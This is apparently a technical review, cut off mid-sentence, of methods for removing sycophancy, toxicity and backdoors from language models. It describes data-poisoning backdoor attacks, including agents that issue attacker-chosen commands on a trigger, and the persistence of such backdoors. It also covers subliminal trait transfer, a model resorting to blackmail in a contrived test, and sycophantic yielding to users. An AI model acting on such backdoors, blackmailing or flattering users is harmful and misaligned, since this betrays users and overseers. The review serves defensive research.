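The effects of different system prompts tried for this experiment also suggest that sycophancy is more than one behavior. Telling a model that it yields to social pressure and changes disputed answers raised its sycophancy rate from 22.6 to 38.6 percent. Telling it that it was "extremely sycophantic" and always agreed with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points. A filter for text that looks sycophantic could easily miss the examples that teach a model to give in when a user disputes its answer.

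### Was the habit already there?

Blank and colleagues cite earlier evidence that sycophancy arises after pretraining, and their own experiments show that preference training can more than double it. But the fourth column of the table shows that, before any preference training, the model already gave in 97.5 percent of the time when the user named a particular wrong answer, such as by insisting that the answer was B. Preference training mainly made it yield to vaguer objections as well.

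None of the remedies in the table would pass the completeness test, because a prompt that names a wrong answer still triggers the habit. The test required a single-letter reply, so part of the 97.5 percent may come from a tendency to repeat the last letter mentioned, which would be a different weakness from sycophancy.

The model had also been through ordinary fine-tuning already, so the figure doesn't prove that the habit comes from pretraining. The evidence that it does is indirect. Vetter and colleagues found that features which control misalignment exist in models before the harmful fine-tuning. But those models were already chat assistants, and the link to web documents is a correlation. Blank and colleagues did not change the pretraining data, so we don't know from their work how sycophantic a model would be if it were pretrained on less flattery.

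### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up a habit that nobody can find in its training data, even by examining individual examples closely. Cloud, Le and colleagues described an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They had a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, write unrelated material such as lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the lists developed the same preference. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student this way, and traits could pass through computer code or written reasoning as well as numbers.

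According to Anthropic's account, neither language models told to look for the trait nor researchers who read many examples could reliably detect it. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers written by a version of GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes the fondness for owls. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the size of the step. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

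δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or, at worst, not away from them. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the argument fails.

Transmission can fail or be imprecise. In a discussion of *Subliminal Learning*, one of the researchers said that they had failed to transmit a desire for wealth, and that a student trained on numbers generated by the owl-loving model might also become fonder of other birds.

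This is close to the hardest case for a developer who sorts documents into H and G, because the same list of numbers would belong to H for one model and to G for another. But subliminal learning in this strict sense probably doesn't explain the sycophancy results, because the student was an OLMo model and the most influential teachers were Qwen models.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

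Companies often fine-tune a new model on answers written by an existing one, so the old model's behaviors can carry over to the new one. Google DeepMind's June 2026 research update, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, examines this in Gemini models. A companion post reported that Gemini models with only pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. Most of the properties tested therefore arose before reinforcement learning.

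The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. To find the source of these traits, they took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini model on answers from different teacher models. The student doubted the date and used blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on OLMo's original answers or answers from two Chinese models. The prompts were identical, so the traits must have come from the answers.

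They next mixed answers from Gemini and OLMo's data at random. Doubts about the date rose almost in proportion to Gemini's share, as a weighted sum would predict. Blackmail appeared at a smaller Gemini share than a linear relationship would predict.

The most revealing experiments used two small groups of prompts. In 734 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date, and in 540, one involved role play. The team used the date group to study doubts about the date and the role-play group to study blackmail, and found the same pattern in both.

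| Answers for the small group | Answers for all other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Gemini | OLMo data | Present |
| OLMo data | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Present |

In the middle two rows, Gemini's answers to this group of prompts were enough to cause the trait, and replacing them with OLMo's removed it. These results would normally identify the responsible data, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Apparently, the remaining Gemini answers were similar enough to the deleted ones for the student to generalize Gemini's behavior to the missing prompts. OLMo's answers trained it to behave differently on those prompts. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that adding stories about well-behaved AI had more effect than removing writing about AI.

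The team had several possible explanations for the failure of filtering. Mild examples of a trait may get past the filter and generalize to stronger forms. Alternatively, the student may infer its persona from all of its training data, so removing a few examples would hardly change the result. The experiments did not settle which explanation is right, but they counted against subliminal learning, because the teacher and the student had different starting weights, and against a single "Gemini" persona that carries all three traits, because the traits responded differently.

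How much distress a model expressed, for example, depended little on the teacher. When the team trained both base models on OLMo's data, the Gemini model also expressed more distress than the OLMo model. Some of this tendency may therefore come from pretraining, although the OLMo prompts may not have specified how a model should respond to such treatment.

The results are preliminary, and OLMo is a weak comparison for blackmail because it rarely identified blackmail as an option. The results still show a limit of attribution by deletion. The team points out that such methods suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, but work badly when any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour. Replacing the answers avoids this problem but requires a teacher without the trait, and that teacher may pass on other unwanted traits.

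## Backdoors

Deleting 60,000 examples did not remove sycophancy because the model could still learn it from the remaining data. Deletion should work better on a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger, because an attacker writes all the documents that cause it and each one contains the trigger.

In mixture terms, H is the distribution of the poisoned documents, and its text barely overlaps with the rest. Suppose α is 10⁻⁶, every poisoned document contains the trigger, and the trigger has a probability of 10⁻¹² in clean text. H then has practically no effect until the trigger appears, when Bayes' rule gives odds for H of about 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹², or a million to one.

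The small overlap also makes H easy to identify in theory, since the largest α that fits P exceeds the true α by at most one part in a million.

A perfect subtraction is also easy to describe. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) ask for a model that answers a prompt containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent, and whose answers to ordinary prompts stay the same. These are the tests of completeness and selectivity, respectively.

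### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to install a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

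The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which is close to the α in the example above.

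The mixture view explains why the share of poisoned text matters so little. Extra clean text lowers α, but a trigger that is a trillion times more probable under H more than makes up for a twentyfold reduction. The mixture view does not explain why 100 documents failed. One poisoned document of average length (1,680 tokens) is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ of a 260-billion-token dataset, and the trigger would still raise the odds of H to about 6,500 to one. A program that copied frequencies would therefore have a backdoor after one document, but a network has to learn the behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison.

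The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. A similar-looking string did not cause the switch. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

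The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to backdoors that make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic training after pretraining. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text alone, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

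### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of backdoor persistence, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that some survived safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the study also suggested that adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, may teach a model to recognize the trigger better without removing the behaviour.

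Hubinger and colleagues added concentrated poison after pretraining, but an outsider is more likely to be able to alter web pages that end up in a pretraining corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, therefore poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus and trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on it. In three of their attacks, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt or comply with harmful requests. A fourth had no trigger and shifted the model's stated beliefs about products and facts for every user.

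All of these effects except compliance with harmful requests persisted after clean fine-tuning and preference training. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the corpus was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. The difference may also arise because safety training directly teaches models to refuse such requests, but does nothing to stop them from writing gibberish after a string that never appears in that training.

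*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports the second explanation, because its models were strong enough to learn the behaviour. Poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data made the attack succeed on more than 90 percent of triggered prompts. Clean preference training then disabled the backdoor. So the *Sleeper Agents* result does not hold for every backdoor, even when the poison enters during fine-tuning.

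In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious behaviour in agents, models that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining corpus, then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to issue a command the attacker had chosen. The table shows the share of test prompts on which it did so at least once in 32 attempts.

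| Model size | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower, but an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times. Preference training and reinforcement learning had little effect on the strongest backdoor, whose rate was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent at the end of training. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and they matched clean models on tests of ability.

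Posterior odds imply the opposite order for the two triggers. A string absent from clean text should bring out H almost every time, while an ordinary string is weaker evidence for H. If clean documents contain the ordinary string once in 10,000 and α is 0.001, the odds of H are ten to one, and if α is 0.000001, they are one to 100. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ordinary trigger was part of the user's request and the rare one was in material attached to an unrelated task. Still, the rare trigger's success rate of 10.5 percent over 32 attempts shows that clean training can suppress the response to a trigger that identifies H almost perfectly.

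The ordinary trigger also included strings that were not in the poisoned documents. New strings of the same kind activated the backdoor 92.0 percent of the time, compared with 92.2 percent for strings from those documents. A defender who removed the response to the known strings could leave the response to similar strings intact.

### Finding the poison and training again

A defender may try to find the poisoned documents, train a new model without them, or remove their effect from the existing model. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

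Filters may catch gibberish or abuse, but Zhang and colleagues expect them to miss poison written in normal English. The documents Hu and colleagues used resembled everyday technical writing, and an ordinary trigger leaves no strange string to search for. Data attribution should work better on a backdoor than on sycophancy because so few documents cause a backdoor. But attribution needs an instance of the behaviour to trace, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may never see one. Kim and colleagues cite recent methods that flag suspicious training examples or reconstruct a trigger from the finished model.

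A filter also needs high recall. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, the filter must catch 96 percent of them to leave only 100, the number at which the gibberish attack failed. The word list for dangerous biology reached 98 percent on its test, but its makers knew what vocabulary to look for.

Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor if the defender has found every poisoned document. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any remaining poison can reintroduce the trigger into the new model, so they designed an unlearning method that works from an incomplete set of poisoned examples. It reduced the average accuracy loss to 1.41 percent, from 5.68 percent with the earlier method it builds on.

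### Removing the effect from a finished model

Unlearning poisoned data is hard even when every poisoned example is known. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They gave each method all the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the compute used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

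The results depended heavily on the kind of poison. Further training on clean images worked fairly well against poison that lowered overall accuracy, raising accuracy from 69.6 to 86.7 percent in the worst case. It usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but did not have a similar effect in GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that the success of unlearning varies with the type and setting of the attack.

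Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed how incomplete removal can look complete. They added faint random noise to some training examples and recorded it. If a model has forgotten those examples, its gradients should be unrelated to the recorded noise. But the gradients were still related to the noise after unlearning, even when a standard test for traces of training examples found almost nothing.

They propose two reasons for the failures. Poison may move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. It may also move them at right angles to the directions in which clean examples move them, so even long training on clean data could fail to reverse the change. They tested these ideas on linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than a language model.

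If the second reason is right, it explains why a backdoor resists clean training and also suggests a way to subtract the backdoor. A change at right angles to everything else could be removed without disturbing the rest, as long as the defender has poisoned examples to estimate it from.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, did this with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Starting from backdoored weights θ, they trained briefly on more examples with the trigger, which gave new weights θ₊. The difference is a task vector, meaning the change in weights that a piece of fine-tuning produces. They then moved the original weights the other way:

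θ′ = θ − k(θ₊ − θ),

where they chose k by testing several values. When they knew the trigger, this removed about 99 percent of the backdoor's effect and kept 96 percent of the accuracy on clean images. For one common trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 99.96 to 0.02 percent, and accuracy fell from 88.8 to 85.6 percent.

A vector from a model trained on one set of images could also remove the same kind of backdoor from models trained on other sets. This usually worked even when the trigger led to a different wrong label, which suggests the vector mainly represents the response to the trigger. In the worst case, though, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 62.9 percent.

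When the trigger was unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues used a program that searches for a small image pattern with an effect similar to the trigger's. Subtraction worked well on three of four attacks in the smaller CLIP model, but the program could not detect the fourth. In the larger model, one of the three detected backdoors still succeeded 15 percent of the time after subtraction.

Gradient ascent also worked on CLIP when the trigger was known, unlike in several of the earlier experiments. Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that larger models keep the backdoor more separate from other abilities. One or two passes through the data were enough, but gradient ascent was less stable than subtracting a fixed vector, and further passes often sharply reduced accuracy.

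*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor as the difference between poisoned and clean weights, and reports that adding another vector can strengthen or weaken it. One backdoor may strengthen another without being strengthened in return. These interactions matter to developers who merge models by combining their weights. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that their subtraction completely removed a backdoor designed to survive merging, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) applies task vectors to backdoors that appear only after a developer stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. It treats the change caused by rounding as a vector that a defender can counteract.

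### The trigger's link to ordinary skills

The objection to treating a backdoor as a separate component is that only the link between the trigger and the behaviour is separate. A model that switches to German after a trigger uses the same German as when it translates a letter, and an agent that issues a malicious command uses its ordinary knowledge of commands. Deleting everything that produces the behaviour would delete useful skills too. For a backdoor, however, cutting the link may be enough, because it is harmless for the model to still speak German. Removing knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous requires removing the content itself.

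Removing the link between a trigger and the behavior it causes can also weaken a model's safeguards. Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in two language models with 4 billion weights each, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They compared average activations with and without the trigger and found that a single direction captured most of the backdoor, but it overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. When they deleted it from one Gemma model, the attack's success rate fell to 5.5 percent, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points.

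Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor while holding four refusal directions fixed. Let b be the backdoor direction, with length 1, R a matrix whose columns are the refusal directions, and u the part of b at right angles to all of them. Each edited weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|².

Since bᵀu equals |u|², the new matrix's output has no component along b. Its output along the refusal directions is unchanged because u is orthogonal to them. A second adjustment corrects small errors that accumulate across layers. In the same Gemma model, the full method limited the rise in harmful answers to 5.8 points.

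In the formula, the size of the edit is proportional to 1/|u|, so greater entanglement requires a larger edit. If the cosine between b and its nearest refusal direction within R's span is 0.6, |u| is 0.8 and the edit is 1.25 times as large as it would be without overlap. If the cosine is 0.99, the edit is about seven times as large. If b lies entirely within R's span, u is zero and no edit can satisfy both conditions.

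The results below are averages over six attacks. The distribution shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the backdoored model on ordinary prompts, so a smaller value means the model's behaviour changed less.

| Method | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Distribution shift, Gemma | Distribution shift, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
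| Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts with the trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.03 | 0.11 |

NEEDLE was least effective against a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. This backdoor still succeeded up to 15.5 percent of the time. The formula predicts this difficulty because the unwanted behaviour is itself a refusal. NEEDLE also requires a known trigger, so it doesn't help a defender who cannot find one.

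Huang and colleagues studied a defence against an unknown backdoor, using an agent with 8 billion weights. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this removes the unknown backdoor too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56 percent of the time. In some of the other cases, the network still responded to the old trigger, but with the new behaviour.

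Training away the second backdoor usually removed what was left of the first. In 35 of 40 runs where Huang and colleagues tracked this step in detail, the original attack then succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. When one model contained several backdoors, training away a known one eliminated 52 of 60 others. This helps defenders but fits poorly with the mixture view, since subtracting one component should leave the others in place. The backdoors probably shared some of the mechanism for responding to triggers.

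Huang and colleagues had trained the models to write a particular phrase on recognizing a trigger. One version of their defence removed the harmful action but preserved the phrase, which shows that a model can still recognize a trigger without acting on it, though the training had deliberately made these separate steps. The team also found traces of the original trigger's effect in the middle layers of a model that had returned to normal answers. Such a model might need to relearn only the last step to regain the backdoor, so a low attack rate immediately after treatment does not show that the removal will last.

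## Subtracting from a finished model

The backdoor repairs all started from a trained model, and so do most attempts to remove harmful knowledge or sycophancy. Editing a large model costs far less than retraining it, and the developer may no longer have the original data. Ideally, each edit would turn P into G, but most do something else, which affects what they remove and what they damage.

### Dividing the output probabilities

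A developer can leave the model alone and correct its probabilities each time it chooses a token. *DExperts* (2021), a method for reducing toxicity, does this with two extra models: an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text and an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication, gives the formula. The new probability of each token is proportional to

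P × (E/H)^k,

where E and H are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, and k sets the strength of the correction.

Contrastive decoding uses a similar ratio to improve open-ended writing, with a large model as the expert and a small one as the "amateur". *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) mentions the largest and smallest versions of GPT-2 as one such pair. The method scores each token by the large model's log probability minus the small model's, and favors text with high scores.

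Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so neither method performs the subtraction in the mixture formula. The earlier example with three kinds of sentence shows the difference. The table leaves out the expert and rescales each result to add up to 1.

| | Everyday | General remarks on cleaning products | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| H | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
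| P divided by H^0.5 | 0.755 | 0.189 | 0.056 |
| P divided by H | 0.863 | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| Subtraction with α = 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 |

With k at 0.5, division removes 44 percent of the hazard sentences and 37 percent of the general remarks. Subtraction removes all of the hazard sentences and only 8 percent of the general remarks. A larger k removes more of both, but no k brings the hazard sentences to zero. If P is a mixture, then

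P/H = α + (1−α)G/H,

which can never fall below α. A sentence that G would never produce still gets a score of α.

Dividing P by H can also favour nonsense. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 under P and one in 10 million under H has a ratio of 100, while everyday sentences have a ratio of 6. To keep the text plausible, *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) first discards every token whose probability under the large model is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This does not make the text safer. If the fraction were a tenth, the cutoff in the example would be 0.06, and the hazard sentences would still be above it.

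A prompt s changes the weight of H from α to w = αH(s)/P(s), so to subtract H literally, the developer would have to compute (P − wH)/(1−w) for each token. If the prompt raises w to 0.99, the formula divides by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in P becomes an error of 0.1 in the result. Subtraction is therefore least reliable for the prompts that bring out H most strongly. The stand-in for H also has to be a true component of P. With one of the badly behaved copies that Wolf and colleagues made, w would exceed 1 after two sentences and the formula would break down, whereas division always gives a valid distribution.

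The method can remove a lot of toxicity, but it becomes less selective. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of making GPT-2 less toxic on prompts chosen to provoke it. DExperts lowered toxicity from 48 to 14 percent, the lowest of the five, but its text was less fluent. The replication reduced k from 2 to 1.5 because the text was repetitive. Running the extra models also makes generating text two to three times slower. If the model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the correction.

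### Negating a task vector

Changing the weights once avoids running extra models. Ilharco and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this in 2022, and Abdelraheem and colleagues later used it to remove backdoors. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and subtracts the resulting change in weights, the task vector τ, from the original weights θ:

θ′ = θ − kτ.

If outputs changed linearly with the weights, the negation would lower each token's log-probability in proportion to how much fine-tuning had raised it. The edited model's probabilities would then be proportional to P × (P/F)^k, where F is the fine-tuned copy's distribution. This would again correct P by division, but the correction would be stored in the weights.

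Real networks only roughly follow that straight line. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied versions of the image model CLIP and found that the straight-line approximation could not fully explain why task vectors work. They identified a different requirement, which they call weight disentanglement. For several task vectors τᵢ with strengths kᵢ, the network's output f on an input x must have the form

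f(x; θ + Σ kᵢτᵢ) = g₀(x) + Σ gᵢ(x; kᵢτᵢ).

Each gᵢ is zero outside task i's set of inputs, and g₀ is zero inside all of these sets. Moving along one task's vector therefore changes the output only for that task's inputs. The sets must not overlap, which is stricter than irreducibility, because irreducibility allows H and G to share most of their text.

A backdoor can meet the stricter condition, because no ordinary prompt contains the trigger. Dual-use knowledge can't, because a worried parent and a poisoner might both ask which cleaning products react with each other. Sycophancy isn't limited to particular inputs either, because a user can state an opinion about anything. Subtracting a vector might still help in the last two cases, but the theory doesn't guarantee that other behaviour will stay unchanged.

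Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested negation on eight image-recognition tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and traffic signs. They subtracted each vector as strongly as they could while keeping 95 percent of the accuracy on a separate control task. In the largest model, average accuracy fell from 64.4 to 18.0 percent on the target tasks and from 75.5 to 72.5 percent on the control task. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network instead lowered target accuracy to 7.9 percent, with the same drop in control accuracy. These tasks are much easier to tell apart than safety advice and poisoning instructions. Interference between tasks also grew once the strengths exceeded 1, so a developer cannot keep subtracting until the behaviour is gone.

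In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trace the property to the network's internal features. They prove, using the straight-line approximation, that task vectors don't interfere if each task relies on its own features, but say this is rarely true in practice. When two tasks share a feature, the vector for one will usually change the output on the other. They found that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly at right angles and treat this as a sign of specialized features, but the evidence is weak because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. As a remedy, they add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of the weight change towards right angles, which improved several methods of combining task vectors.

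Interference can also harm language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that negating a vector too strongly can damage general abilities, and that the effects may differ between demographic groups.

A task vector includes everything the model learned from fine-tuning, even the format and subject matter of the examples. In 2025, Fierro and Roger proposed contrastive weight steering to cancel out these side effects. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to be sycophantic and another to be the opposite, then used the difference between the two sets of weights as the vector. Both copies learn the format, so most of that change cancels. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy, and on unfamiliar prompts it could often do so further than activation steering before the model's general abilities declined. It also removed some of the sycophancy that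 models had picked up while learning another task, without undoing their gains on that task.

Subtracting a vector probably doesn't make a very durable edit. The vector comes from a short fine-tuning run, so someone with the weights could presumably undo much of the edit with a similar run. Someone who also has the vector can add it back in one step.

### Removing directions from the activations

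Activation steering subtracts a fixed vector from the activations h whenever the model runs:

h′ = h − cv,

where v has length 1 and c is the strength. Projection removes only as much of v as the activations contain:

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

Suppose a flattering passage has 5 units of activation along v and a neutral passage has none. Steering with a strength of 4 subtracts 4 units from both, leaving them at 1 and −4. Projection leaves both at 0, but it also removes v when v is useful, such as for recognizing flattery in someone else's letter.

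The softmax at the end of a network turns sums into products, so subtracting a vector from its input scales each token's probability. Steering therefore doesn't subtract H from P either.

Uppaal and colleagues permanently project toxicity out of a model's weights. They treat the activations for a toxic sentence as a sum:

activations ≈ frequent-word part + toxic part + context part.

To isolate the toxic part, the method takes 500 matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and subtracts the activations for one text in each pair from those for the other, which cancels the context because it is roughly the same in both. It then removes the average direction of the non-toxic texts, which reflects common words such as "and" and "the", and finds the main directions that remain in the differences, two for GPT-2 and ten for larger models. Finally, it edits the weights of the middle and upper layers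 so that these layers can no longer add anything along those directions.

In the results below, perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| GPT-2 medium, common words not protected | 48.0% | 9.9% | 29.7 | 94.9 |
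| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 13.8 |

The edit was fairly selective, changing the larger models' average score on seven tests of ability by less than a point. But it was far from complete, and it hardly affected OPT. If the developer skips the step that protects common words (second row), toxicity falls much further because the model writes nonsense.

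Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in up to half of the pairs, with almost no effect on the result. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its difference vector but leaves the vector on the same line. Because the method removes a line along which the two kinds of text differ, it works without specifying which kind is H. In the mixture formula, confusing H with G would ruin the result.

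Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, compared subtracting a fixed vector with projection as ways to reduce sycophancy in three mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small subnetworks and send each token through only a few. To find v, they compared activations on the same question with and without a stated opinion from the user. They then measured how much of the opinion's effect on the answer each edit removed. The last four rows give scores as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

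| | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of opinion removed, fixed vector | 42% | 31% | 38% |
| Effect of opinion removed, projection | 77% | 87% | 60% |
| School mathematics, fixed vector | 72% | 65% | 75% |
| School mathematics, projection | 100% | 92% | 103% |
| 57-subject exam, fixed vector | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| 57-subject exam, projection | 86% | 85% | 80% |

Projection removed more of the effect and hurt mathematics performance much less, but it lowered the exam scores more. Hassani and colleagues emphasize the improvement in mathematics, but losing 14 to 20 percent of the score on a broad exam is a serious failure of selectivity. They edited only the token at which the model chooses its answer, so the results don't show how the edit would affect a long reply. Telling the models to be objective made them 8 to 29 percent more sensitive to the user's opinion.

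### Is there one direction for sycophancy?

These methods assume that a developer can find the right direction. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found several directions that work about equally well. They made one vector for sycophancy from about 2,000 labelled pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They also took vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge from an existing library built without sycophancy data. However, they tuned the strength of every vector on questions about sycophancy.

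The test used philosophical questions on which the user had stated a view, and measured the log odds that the model would choose the answer that matched that view. On average, the role vectors achieved 68 percent of the targeted vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent in Qwen 3 32B. Yet they were almost at right angles to it, with absolute cosines below 0.17. If the targeted vector were the only direction controlling sycophancy, steering at right angles to it should have had little effect.

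Random vectors of the same length as the role vectors also reduced Qwen's sycophancy. The role vectors did only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better, so some of their effect may come simply from disturbing the model. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the role vectors did 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations better. But the Skeptic vector lowered Gemma's share of sycophantic answers by only 9.6 percentage points, from 59.7 percent. Steering towards agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably make the models more sycophantic.

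In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that carry the user's opinion. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong answer. They then copied activations from the run with the correct answer into the run with the wrong one, one attention head at a time, to see which heads restored the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion reached the end of the prompt at around layer 12, and the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards.

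Switching off a small set of the earlier heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on questions without an opinion. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten heads that mattered most for multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten for open questions.

Like removing a backdoor, this edit cuts the link between a cue in the prompt and the answer, but leaves the model's knowledge and its ability to flatter in place. Because opinion and answer are separate, the edit is more selective than deleting everything that looks like agreement. But when the user asked only "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the correct answer, so an edit aimed at stated opinions would miss them and fail the test of completeness. Blank and colleagues' experiments with system prompts also suggested that sycophancy is more than one behaviour.

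Anyone with the weights can leave out steering and projection applied at run time, so these methods are no more durable than corrected probabilities. Writing the edit into the weights prevents this, but further training can restore the behaviour. In Nadaf's experiments, most of a persona's representation returned to the space that one such edit had cleared.

### What unlearning objectives aim for

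Unlearning methods train the model again, with one term in the objective for the forget set and another for the retain set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compares three common methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning randomizes the model's activations on the forget set. Entropy maximization trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set.

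Gradient difference comes closest to a true subtraction, but it usually subtracts from the wrong distribution. Let p be the model's distribution. If the retain set is a sample of G and the forget set a sample of H, the method minimizes

−Σ (Gᵢ − Hᵢ) log pᵢ,

summed over the kinds of sentence. In the example, G is (0.725, 0.275, 0), so the differences are 0.625, −0.125 and −0.5. Training drives the probability of every kind with a negative difference towards zero. If it continues long enough, the model produces only everyday sentences, even though general remarks about cleaning products make up 27.5 percent of the wanted text. The retain set contains no H, so there was nothing to subtract from it.

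Suppose the developer instead trains on the unsorted corpus and gives the forget term a weight of α. The objective becomes

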